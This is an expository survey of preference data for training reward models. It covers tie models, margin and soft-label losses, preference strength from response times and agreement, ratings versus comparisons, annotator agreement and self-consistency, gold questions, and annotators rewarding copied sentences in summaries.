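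$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j} + 2\nu e^{(r_i + r_j)/2}}, \qquad P(i \sim j) = \frac{2\nu e^{(r_i + r_j)/2}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j} + 2\nu e^{(r_i + r_j)/2}}.$$

Here $\nu$ has a different scale. Equally good responses tie half the time if $\nu$ is 3 in the Rao–Kupper model or 1 in Davidson's. With those settings and a true gap of 1 between A and B, the models predict:

| | A wins | Tie | B wins | Gap learned if ties are dropped | Gap learned if ties count half |
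|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% | 1 | 0.5 |

If Davidson's model is right, dropping ties wastes data but leaves the gaps correct, and counting each tie as half a win for each response shrinks every gap by the same factor, which a developer can undo by changing the penalty. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, dropping ties exaggerates A's lead, because their threshold turns 35% of A's wins into ties but 59% of B's.

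Pairs in which one response is much better than the other could show which model fits better. When the two responses' scores differ by 3, the Rao–Kupper model predicts ties 11% of the time and Davidson's predicts 30%. To check, a developer would need repeated judgements of the same pairs.

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) built both models into direct preference optimisation. For their translation experiments, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They treated the best and worst translations as a clear preference and the two with the closest scores as a tie.

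Adding the tied pairs to ordinary training, with the marginally better translation labelled as the winner, made the policy worse. With either tie model, the policy did about as well as one trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to its starting point. The tie models also made the policy better at identifying ties. At the weakest penalty, a policy trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of new ties under the Rao–Kupper rule. Training with the Rao–Kupper model changed these figures to 75% and 72%.

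The policy trained only on clear pairs usually developed a strong preference for one of two nearly equal translations. This is a good reason to keep ties. But an automatic measure defined these ties, and the researchers assumed that equal responses tie half the time, so human ties may behave differently. The experiment also didn't test half labels, because the ordinary training treated every tied pair as a win for one response.

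### Margins, weights and soft labels

Many annotation forms ask how much better the chosen response is. A developer can use the answer in at least three ways.

*Llama 2* subtracts a margin $m$ from the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, giving the loss $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$. The margin is larger for stronger preferences, and the loss keeps pushing the scores apart until the gap is well above it. Meta found that margins made *Llama 2*'s helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs that were easier to tell apart.

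Wang and colleagues instead multiply the loss by the grade $m$, giving $-m\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. A pair graded "much better" then counts as much as three graded "slightly better", but the gap between the two rewards doesn't have to reach any particular size.

A soft label replaces the certain win with a probability $q$:

$$-q\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) - (1-q)\log\sigma(r_l - r_w).$$

If three of four annotators prefer A, we can set $q$ to 0.75, and the best-fitting gap is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. For a half-and-half tie, $q$ is 0.5. We could also set $q$ to 0.6 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better", though we'd be choosing those numbers ourselves.

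The table shows how hard each loss pushes the scores apart when the gap is already 2:

| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | +0.27 | +0.73 |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | +0.12 | +0.36 |
| Soft label of 0.6 or 0.95 | −0.28 | +0.07 |

Only the soft label narrows the gap between two scores when that gap is too large for a slight preference. It also keeps the score of a response that never loses from growing without limit, because the best-fitting gap is finite for any $q$ below 1.

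Margins can distort the scores. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer A, and every annotator, whichever response they prefer, rates it "slightly better". Weighting leaves the fitted gap at 1, but a margin of 1 widens it to 1.65, even though the annotators said the difference was slight.

Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary, margin and weighted losses on the same human data, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model should score the better of two responses higher. The ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the weighted loss scored 92.7. The margin improved results on safety but worsened them on reasoning. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that a margin is the best use of the grades.

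### Can strength be inferred without asking?

People usually take longer over close decisions, so a quick choice may indicate a strong preference. Annotation software can record the time without any extra work from annotators. But the time also depends on how fast the annotator works and how long the responses are.

*ResponseRank* deals with this by using only the order of the times, and only within groups of comparable judgements, such as those by a single annotator. Suppose she chose A over B in 1.2 seconds and C over D in 2.3. The method ranks the first *comparison* above the second and applies the Plackett–Luce formula, using the gaps $r_A - r_B$ and $r_C - r_D$ as the scores. It then adds an imaginary item at the bottom of the ranking with a fixed score of 0, so that the loss also pushes every gap to be positive.

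If the two gaps are 2 and 1, this ranking has the same probability, 0.486, as the order A, B, C for moon answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Strength of preference can also help a reward model rank responses. If an annotator strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C, even if nobody has compared B and C directly.

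In simulations with made-up response times, the method was as accurate as Bradley–Terry with only 61% to 83% of the data. The researchers then tried it on MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair. They trained reward models using different signals of strength and tested them on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark:

| Signal of strength | Result compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points better |
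| Annotator's own grade, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points better, possibly by chance |
| Response time | No useful signal |

Response times may have failed because MultiPref's annotators spent much of the recorded time grading several qualities and writing justifications, rather than choosing between responses. Response times might still work with a simpler form.

Using agreement matched Bradley–Terry's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four judgements, which a developer could have used to label four different pairs once each. Agreement is the same kind of evidence as a choice frequency, so it too may reflect how obvious a difference is rather than how much it matters.

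Ranking comparisons at random also improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs, apparently because it reduced overfitting, so some of the method's benefit didn't come from preference strength. Random ranking didn't help on RewardBench 2, which makes the three-point gain from ranking by agreement more convincing.

### Do people rate and rank the same way?

Ratings seem to record strength of preference more directly. If an annotator gives the safe bleach answer a 7 and the dangerous one a 1, and gives the two notes a 6 and a 5, the data show a gap of six points for the first pair and one point for the second. We would at least hope that people's ratings and rankings agree about which response is better.

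Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared ratings with rankings on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They recruited 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirteen rated single responses from 1 to 7, and the other thirteen compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three of them. They then checked whether the workers who compared pairs had chosen the response with the higher rating.

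The two methods disagreed on about 59% of pairs. This sounds as if people usually contradict themselves, but the breakdown is much less dramatic:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods favoured the same response | 27.3% |
| Both gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Only the ratings tied | 27.5% |
| Only the comparisons tied | 17.5% |
| The methods favoured opposite responses | 14.2% |

Ties that appear in only one method account for 45 of the 59 points. Some of these ties may come from rounding. Bansal and colleagues describe combining three people's ratings by rounding their average to a whole number. If they did so here too, averages of 4.6 and 5.4 would count as a tie.

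The two methods picked opposite winners in 14% of all pairs. Both methods picked a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and they disagreed in about one third of those. The second figure is more worrying, because picking winners by coin flip would produce disagreement in half.

But different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so we need to know how often two people disagree when they use the same method. For comparisons, the researchers checked a fourth annotator's answer against the majority of the other three, giving full credit for a match and half credit if only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%.

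In the table, the methods matched on 40.6% of pairs, and the same half credit for one-sided ties adds 22.5 points, for a total of 63.1%. So ratings agreed with comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons agreed with other people's. Neither figure is far above the score of about 56% that random answers with the same proportions of ties and wins would get.

Most of the 59% therefore looks like ordinary disagreement between annotators. The check isn't perfect, because combining three people's answers on each side should reduce noise, so we'd expect better agreement than when three people are compared with one. The two methods may still differ, but we can't tell from the human data by how much.

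A further experiment supports this. The researchers collected ratings of both responses side by side and compared them with the original ratings of single responses. The two sets disagreed on 58% of pairs, even though both were ratings.

GPT-3.5 rated and compared the same responses, and its ratings contradicted its comparisons on 58% of about 42,000 pairs. This is evidence of a real difference between the two methods, because the disagreement can't come from using different people. Ties explain much of GPT-3.5's inconsistency too, since it rated both responses equally in more than half the pairs. But when both methods produced a winner, the winners were different 38% of the time.

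The workers' explanations suggest how a reversal can happen. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules, and both responses broke them. Two of the three people comparing the responses preferred the second. One of them called the second response a riddle and found the first "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated the second response on its own went through the rules and gave it a 1 and two 2s, while the first response got two 4s and a 5. People may be more inclined to check a response against the instructions when they rate it, and to focus on how the responses differ when they compare them.

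### Does each method favour its own models?

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. People then judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, by comparing the two or rating each separately.

| How people judged | Gain from the ratings-trained model | Gain from the comparison-trained model |
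|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are relative to a random Alpaca response. The researchers conclude that each way of judging favours models trained on the same kind of data. The human results support this for comparisons but not for ratings. People comparing responses favoured the comparison-trained model by about six points, but when people rated responses, the models differed by 0.7 points on 553 instructions, which is effectively a tie.

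The pattern is clearer when GPT-3.5 is the judge. With a different network as the reward model, the ratings-trained model won by 5.7 points when judged by ratings, and the comparison-trained model won by 3.4 points when judged by comparisons. The effect remained when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the loss doesn't explain it. However, GPT-3.5 also supplied the training data, so a reward model could learn GPT-3.5's quirks under each method and score well when the same quirks appear in the test.

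A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of feedback may therefore overestimate the improvement. Using the other kind for at least part of the test would be an easy way to check for this.

### The same experts, both ways

The cleanest comparison of agreement comes from a study of art criticism, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. They rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition, and also compared pairs of paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed. Having the same experts use both methods avoids the main weakness of Bansal's study, where different people used each method.

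The researchers used Elo to turn each expert's comparisons into a ranking, then measured how well the experts' rankings agreed. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. Comparisons produced more agreement in 14 of 15 combinations of category and quality, and their advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

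Comparisons had two advantages over ratings. Each expert made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, and rating 50 paintings on a five-point scale must produce many ties. Zhao and colleagues addressed the first by equalising the number of judgements, and report that comparisons still agreed better. A finer scale might have helped the ratings by reducing ties.

The ratings also helped put the categories of paintings on a common scale. The comparisons didn't do this because they ranked paintings only within each category, just as comparisons within a prompt don't make scores comparable across prompts. So the researchers used paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on as anchors and fitted the rest of the scale around them. With these anchors, two methods of converting comparisons into scores gave nearly identical results, differing by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point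 scale, compared with 0.282 without anchors.

This may not carry over to text, because an annotator has to read two long answers and remember the first, while an expert can take in two paintings at a glance. But using comparisons to set the order and a few reliable ratings to set the scale seems sensible for text too.

### Which kind of data trains a better reward model?

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the same annotators rated each of two responses from 1 to 5 and then chose between them, so Wang and colleagues could train reward models on both kinds of data for the same responses. The models trained on ratings learned to predict the score by minimising the squared error.

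| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons weighted by grade | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Ratings beat plain comparisons by 1.5 points, but most of that advantage disappeared when the comparisons also recorded strength of preference. Using both ratings and comparisons worked best. These results give no sign that ratings are too noisy to train on, which OpenAI's researchers had feared in 2019 when they saw scores drift. However, these annotators were better supervised, and several people judged every pair.

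The ratings and choices also agreed far better than in Bansal's study. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference between them. The procedure probably explains much of this agreement, because annotators who have just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 are unlikely to choose the second.

Comparisons still added detail, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A five-point scale is too coarse to show such differences, which may be why early attempts to turn the ratings into pairs for Bradley–Terry training gave poor results.

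RewardBench, though, tests only whether a reward model puts two responses to the same prompt in the right order. The main reason to record strength of preference is to make trade-offs between prompts, so RewardBench can't settle whether cardinal feedback is better.

Ratings may fail at those trade-offs too, because the scale limits how far apart two scores can be. If the two thank-you notes get a 5 and a 4, the two bleach answers can be at most four points apart on a five-point scale, however many people the gas might injure. Suppose policy X gives the dangerous answer 10% of the time instead of 20%. Its bleach answers then lose 0.4 points on average, while policy Y's notes lose 0.5. The ratings would favour X, even though it sometimes tells users how to make poisonous gas.

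## How much do annotators agree with each other and with themselves?

In most preference datasets, two trained annotators choosing between two responses agree between 70% and 80% of the time. They would agree 50% of the time if they chose at random, so their agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect.

### Raw agreement and chance

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group of annotators, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, perhaps because their pairs were easier to judge. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, but they were choosing from four responses, so they were less likely to agree by chance than annotators choosing between two.

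Their paper reports the hired annotators' agreement rates inconsistently. In the main text, the researchers agreed with them 38% of the time on cheerful story continuations and 46% on summaries. In the appendix, those are the rates at which the hired annotators agreed with each other, and the researchers agreed with them 44% of the time on continuations and 38% on summaries. The appendix lists all the rates side by side with margins of error, so the main text probably quotes the wrong row. Either way, the hired annotators' agreement rates were much closer to chance than the researchers' were.

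Statisticians put different tasks on one scale with a measure called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. The correction matters most when nearly every answer is the same. In one check in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time. But both gave one label so often that they would have agreed 97.77% of the time by chance, so kappa was −0.010.

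Agreement in recent datasets is close to InstructGPT's. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs.

Counting ties lowers measured agreement a good deal. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which people agreed about 63% of the time when a tie counted as an answer, and 81% when the researchers excluded ties, which removes many of the closest pairs.

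| Who judged | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers, stories | 62% | 25% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: hired annotators, stories | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: hired annotators, summaries | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: annotators, summaries | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: training annotators | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
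| Ouyang and colleagues: second group | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Research reports: experts | 71.4% | 50% | 0.43 |
| Zheng and colleagues: ties allowed | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Zheng and colleagues: ties left out | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |

The chance figures assume that every answer is equally likely, and the InstructGPT rows assume that ties don't count.

Agreement depends as much on how hard the pairs are as on who judges them. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries, they agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two varied samples from the same policy. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, which paired a sample from an early model with a Reddit user's summary. Agreement reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that gain must come from correcting mistakes, as when one person points out an invented fact that the other missed. But some may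 come from compromise, as when one person gives way on whether brevity matters more than coverage, and the 95% figure doesn't separate the two.

### How often is one annotator right?

Suppose every pair has one right answer, and each annotator finds it with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If that equals 0.726, then

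$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.726 - 1}}{2} = 0.836.$$

Each annotator is therefore right about 84% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would score only about 84% when developers test it on the annotators' choices, because the other 16% of the labels are wrong.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators in their training groups, about as well as another annotator would. If the models' mistakes were also independent of the annotators' mistakes, the models picked the right answer about 83% of the time. For annotators outside the training groups, the models predicted 69.6% of choices, which by the same calculation means they picked the right answer 79% of the time.

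If each pair has one right answer and annotators make mistakes independently, a 71.4% agreement rate between them means a model could match their labels up to 83% of the time. People often treat the agreement rate as the ceiling instead. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls its 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, and concludes that its model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap, but a ceiling of 83% would leave a lot of room for improvement.

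But some pairs may have no right answer. Let $m$ be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular response in a pair. A reward model does best on that pair by predicting the popular response, which matches an annotator's choice with probability $m$. If $m$ is the same for every pair, the arithmetic is the same as before and InstructGPT's ceiling is 84%. At the other extreme, annotators are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. Agreement of 72.6% then means that 45.2% of pairs are unanimous, and the ceiling is 0.452 + 0.548 × 0.5 = 72.6%. Every other mixture gives a ceiling between these two, so InstructGPT's reward model might have had anywhere from almost nothing to 11 points left to gain.

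Some pairs in Stiennon's summary dataset are clearly much closer than others. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples with 22 votes each, one split 11 to 11 and the other 22 to 0. If everyone were right 83% of the time on every pair, as 72% agreement would imply, an even split would turn up about once in 3,500 pairs with 22 votes. Most pairs had only one vote, so very few can have had 22, and chance is unlikely to explain the even split.

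However, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If annotators were right 83% of the time on every pair, the majority would be right 92% of the time, and agreement would rise to 78%. If annotators were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, voting would gain nothing, because the majority on an evenly split pair is as random as a single vote. The measured rise suggests a ceiling of about 80% for their data, provided that the pairs they tested were typical and the researchers judged much as the annotators did.

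Agreement also can't reveal mistakes that annotators share. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate. This may be because they are more accurate than people or just because they share the same biases.

### Close pairs should split people

If 55% of people prefer one response to another, two people chosen at random will agree only 50.5% of the time, even if both read carefully. Discarding such pairs to raise the agreement rate leaves a developer with only the easy pairs, without the evidence that some responses should have similar scores.

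Discarding pairs on which annotators disagree also distorts the scores. Suppose three annotators judge each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs. A pair in which 90% of annotators prefer the same response is kept 73% of the time, and a pair with a 60% preference only 28% of the time. When the 60% pair is kept, all three annotators chose the more popular response in 77% of cases, because requiring unanimity cubes the odds, from 1.5 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. Gaps in Bradley–Terry scores are the logarithms of these odds, so the rule triples every gap. If the developer doesn't adjust the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the effect is the same as cutting that penalty to a third.

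Gooding and Mansoor tested how selecting training pairs by annotator agreement affects a reward model's accuracy. They drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from Stiennon's summaries: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one that copied the spread of agreement in the full dataset, and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 random pairs. The set that copied the full dataset's spread gave the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set the least accurate by a clear margin.

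They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. In this table, 1 would mean that a model ordered the summaries exactly as the experts did, and 0 that there was no relation:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
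| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on high-agreement pairs seems to have learned to spot factual errors, while the one trained on the mixed set seems to have learned more about relevance, which is harder to judge. But the random set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixed set, and its model did far better than the mixed-set model on factual consistency, so differences of that size may be partly due to chance. The low-agreement result is more convincing, because that model came last on every quality. It also produced the worst policy when the researchers used it to train a small summariser, although they measured the summaries only by overlap with reference texts.

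Keeping the natural mix of close and easy pairs seems like a sensible default, because labels on close pairs are mostly random and a model can't learn fine distinctions from easy pairs alone.

### Would the same person choose the same response again?

Asking the same person twice helps to separate wavering from differences in taste, since someone with firm but unusual tastes will repeat her answer.

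There is little evidence on how often annotators agree with themselves when they compare the same responses again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to their own past questions, where one response in each pair drew on a chatbot's memories of them. Three days later, ten people judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs that difference could be due to chance.

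Even judges who knew who was asking, and why, chose differently nearly a third of the time when they repeated a comparison. This suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators may come from individual annotators being inconsistent. But there were only ten judges, and how personal an answer should be may be an unusually hard question to decide.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found annotators much more consistent with themselves. They rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, in reverse order, every new rating fell within one point of the old one. Random ratings would do so about half the time. Agreement between annotators was only modest, so they probably had consistent but different standards. However, similarity is a narrower question than quality, and a one-point change would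 reverse many close preferences.

### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical responses scored by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs, or about 20%.

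That 20% is an imperfect measure of how often people contradict themselves. In 71 of the 136 pairs, the responses weren't identical, so the person may have had a good reason to score them differently. The other 65 pairs had identical text, and 44 of those also came from the same model. The paper doesn't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so a rate for exact repeats can't be calculated. An appendix gives a much higher rate, 54.9%, for a pool of nearly 44,000 pairs with similar prompts, but that pool probably includes many different responses to the same prompt.

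The researchers sorted the 44 exact repeats into four types:

| Type | Example | Scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 | Ask the question better |
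| Measurement artifact | The chatbot repeats the user's question word for word | 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The chatbot agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | 1 | Train on it |

In survey research, a non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. People give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and many stop when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave largely unrelated answers.

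A constructed preference is one that people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate. In the Kanye West case, the annotator may have seen the answer as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Both reactions are fair, so the scores carry some information, but they also depend on what the annotator had in mind that day.

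An annotator's answer may reflect a genuine preference, based on what she values, even if she hasn't quite made up her mind. It may also be a measurement artifact caused by the task, such as when she misreads the response or the scale.

The proportions in the table are less reliable than the types. The researchers labelled a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a reason for anyone to care about the response. All 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges went into that category, as the rule almost guaranteed. One person gave scores of 89 and then 15 to a correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache. That could equally be a non-attitude or a careless click, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

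### Does inconsistency change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that a single researcher had judged equivalent, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version, though one of the two prompts does sound more alarming.

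The paper claims that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average scores by more than 13 points. The 13 points are the gap between the average scores of the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. A simulation in an appendix drew five annotators at a time. The majority verdict flipped for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine the two counts.

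"Inconsistent" here also means that a person's scores varied widely among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to a random selection of that person's scores. A person could be inconsistent in this sense without contradicting an earlier answer. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones could look inconsistent, while someone who scores them all at 95 looks consistent.

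The less consistent annotators were also more lenient. If the two traits go together, adding more annotators won't make the errors cancel out. Age, education, politics and other traits were weak predictors of who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by hiring different kinds of people.

### Objections

Developers can account for noisy annotators by adding terms for each annotator and item to the Bradley–Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge such models but argue that the four types need different treatments, and that more noise parameters can't show whether an answer depends on the question's wording or reflects no real preference. They are right about wording effects, but the ordinary model may handle non-attitudes well enough. If people choose at random between two equally good greetings, each wins half the time and the model correctly gives them equal scores.

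Inattention might explain the inconsistency. The researchers argue against this because the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. Their argument is only partly convincing, because inattention varies with content too. People probably take less care over "Hello" than over a medical question.

RLHF works, which suggests that annotators' errors average out, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that systematic errors don't. They concede that nobody knows how common the problem is across real training data, or whether removing inconsistent answers would improve a reward model. They also say that even a small set of repeated items would help, in response to the objection that checks cost too much. They accept that human feedback may become less important as developers use other training signals, but expect it to remain central to safety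 training and personalisation.

All of this evidence concerns scores, so applying it to rankings is an inference. Rankings should be steadier in one respect, because an annotator who is in a bad mood and scores everything 30 points lower still puts the responses in the same order. But when two responses are close, a small change in judgment can reverse their order, and the ranking doesn't show how small the change was. The 68% from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is more direct evidence, and it gives no reason to think that comparisons are free of the problem.

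### Repeated items and gold questions

Developers can check annotators by giving them some items twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out when this is better than having an expert check the answers in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They assume that an annotator reads carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise chooses at random. She matches the expert with probability $(1 + c\eta)/2$, where $c$ is low if the choices are close or the expert's tastes differ from hers. She matches her own earlier answer with probability $(1 + \eta(1-\delta))/2$, where $\delta$ measures how inconsistent a careful reader is.

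Suppose $c$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.1. The expert agrees with a fully careful annotator 60% of the time and with one who guesses on a fifth of the items 58% of the time, a difference that is almost impossible to detect. The careful annotator repeats their own answers 95% of the time, and the one who sometimes guesses does so 86% of the time. On three of the four datasets examined, an expert would need to check at least 100 to 500 items to judge one annotator reliably, so a company might as well have the expert do the annotation.

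The advantage depends on careful people rarely changing their answers. If participants in the memory study read everything carefully, 68% consistency would put $\delta$ at 0.64 rather than 0.1. Repeats would then be a weak test, since a low score could come from either carelessness or indecision. Repeats also miss annotators who consistently follow a bad rule, such as always picking the longer response or taking "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

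Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. This adds roughly 5% to the cost. With 20 repeats, a measured consistency of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the check will detect random clicking but not slight carelessness.

Gold questions are test items with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that the answers should be nearly certain and that the items should look like the others. They find candidates by taking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared these disguised questions with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". People who got every disguised question right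 were more accurate on ordinary items than people who missed one, and this difference was larger than the one between people who passed and failed the obvious checks.

Gold questions test attention better than judgement, because they have to be easy. Developers sometimes attach severe consequences to failing them anyway. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a video generation project, planted test pairs among 5% of the items and threw out all the data from anyone who failed. It also trained annotators in rounds until agreement stopped changing, and reached a kappa of 0.68, which partly reflects how well they had learned the project's rules.

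A bonus for passing these checks can weaken them, because it gives annotators a reason to do just enough to pass. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that pay rising steadily with the measured score works better when the number of checked items $n$ is large. The company's loss from not seeing annotators' effort then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, compared with roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a pass-or-fail bonus.

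### Do cleaner labels train better reward models?

Instead of removing careless annotators, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is while fitting the scores. With the careful-or-guessing model, annotator $a$ prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1-\eta_a}{2} + \eta_a\,\sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

If an annotator's $\eta_a$ is low, her choices have less influence on the scores. Another version multiplies the score gap by a number for each annotator. At 0.5, someone who would have chosen the better response 73% of the time chooses it 62% of the time. In both versions, a careful annotator with unusual taste can get a low number because she consistently disagrees with the majority. Repeating items would help distinguish her from a careless annotator, because she would give the same answers again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each annotator's share of the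 training loss by her consistency, but they haven't tested whether this improves a reward model.

Stiennon and colleagues report that filtering their training data generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators were unsure of were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the workers who agreed least with the others didn't help either. The team had already trained its annotators and dismissed the worst, so filtering might help more when annotators are careless.

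Filtering the test data can make any reward model look better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 72.8% accuracy, but only on the 291 of 821 judgements in which people called one response "much better". It left out the slight preferences because they were so unstable. That is a reasonable way to measure whether a model gets clear cases right, but the figure isn't comparable with InstructGPT's 72.4%.

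Collecting several labels for each pair makes the labels more reliable, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one so they could cover more pairs.

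## What do annotators reward besides quality?

In early work at OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise text using annotators' choices. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred a simple program that copied the first three sentences to the trained model for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

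Copying does keep a summary accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries from each source and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate. For a model trained on the reference summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Still, accuracy doesn't explain why annotators preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. They may have checked for copying as a shortcut, because it is much quicker than checking a paraphrase.

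Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking annotators to describe or correct a problem in a summary instead of picking the best summary. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still accept that the other has found a real one.

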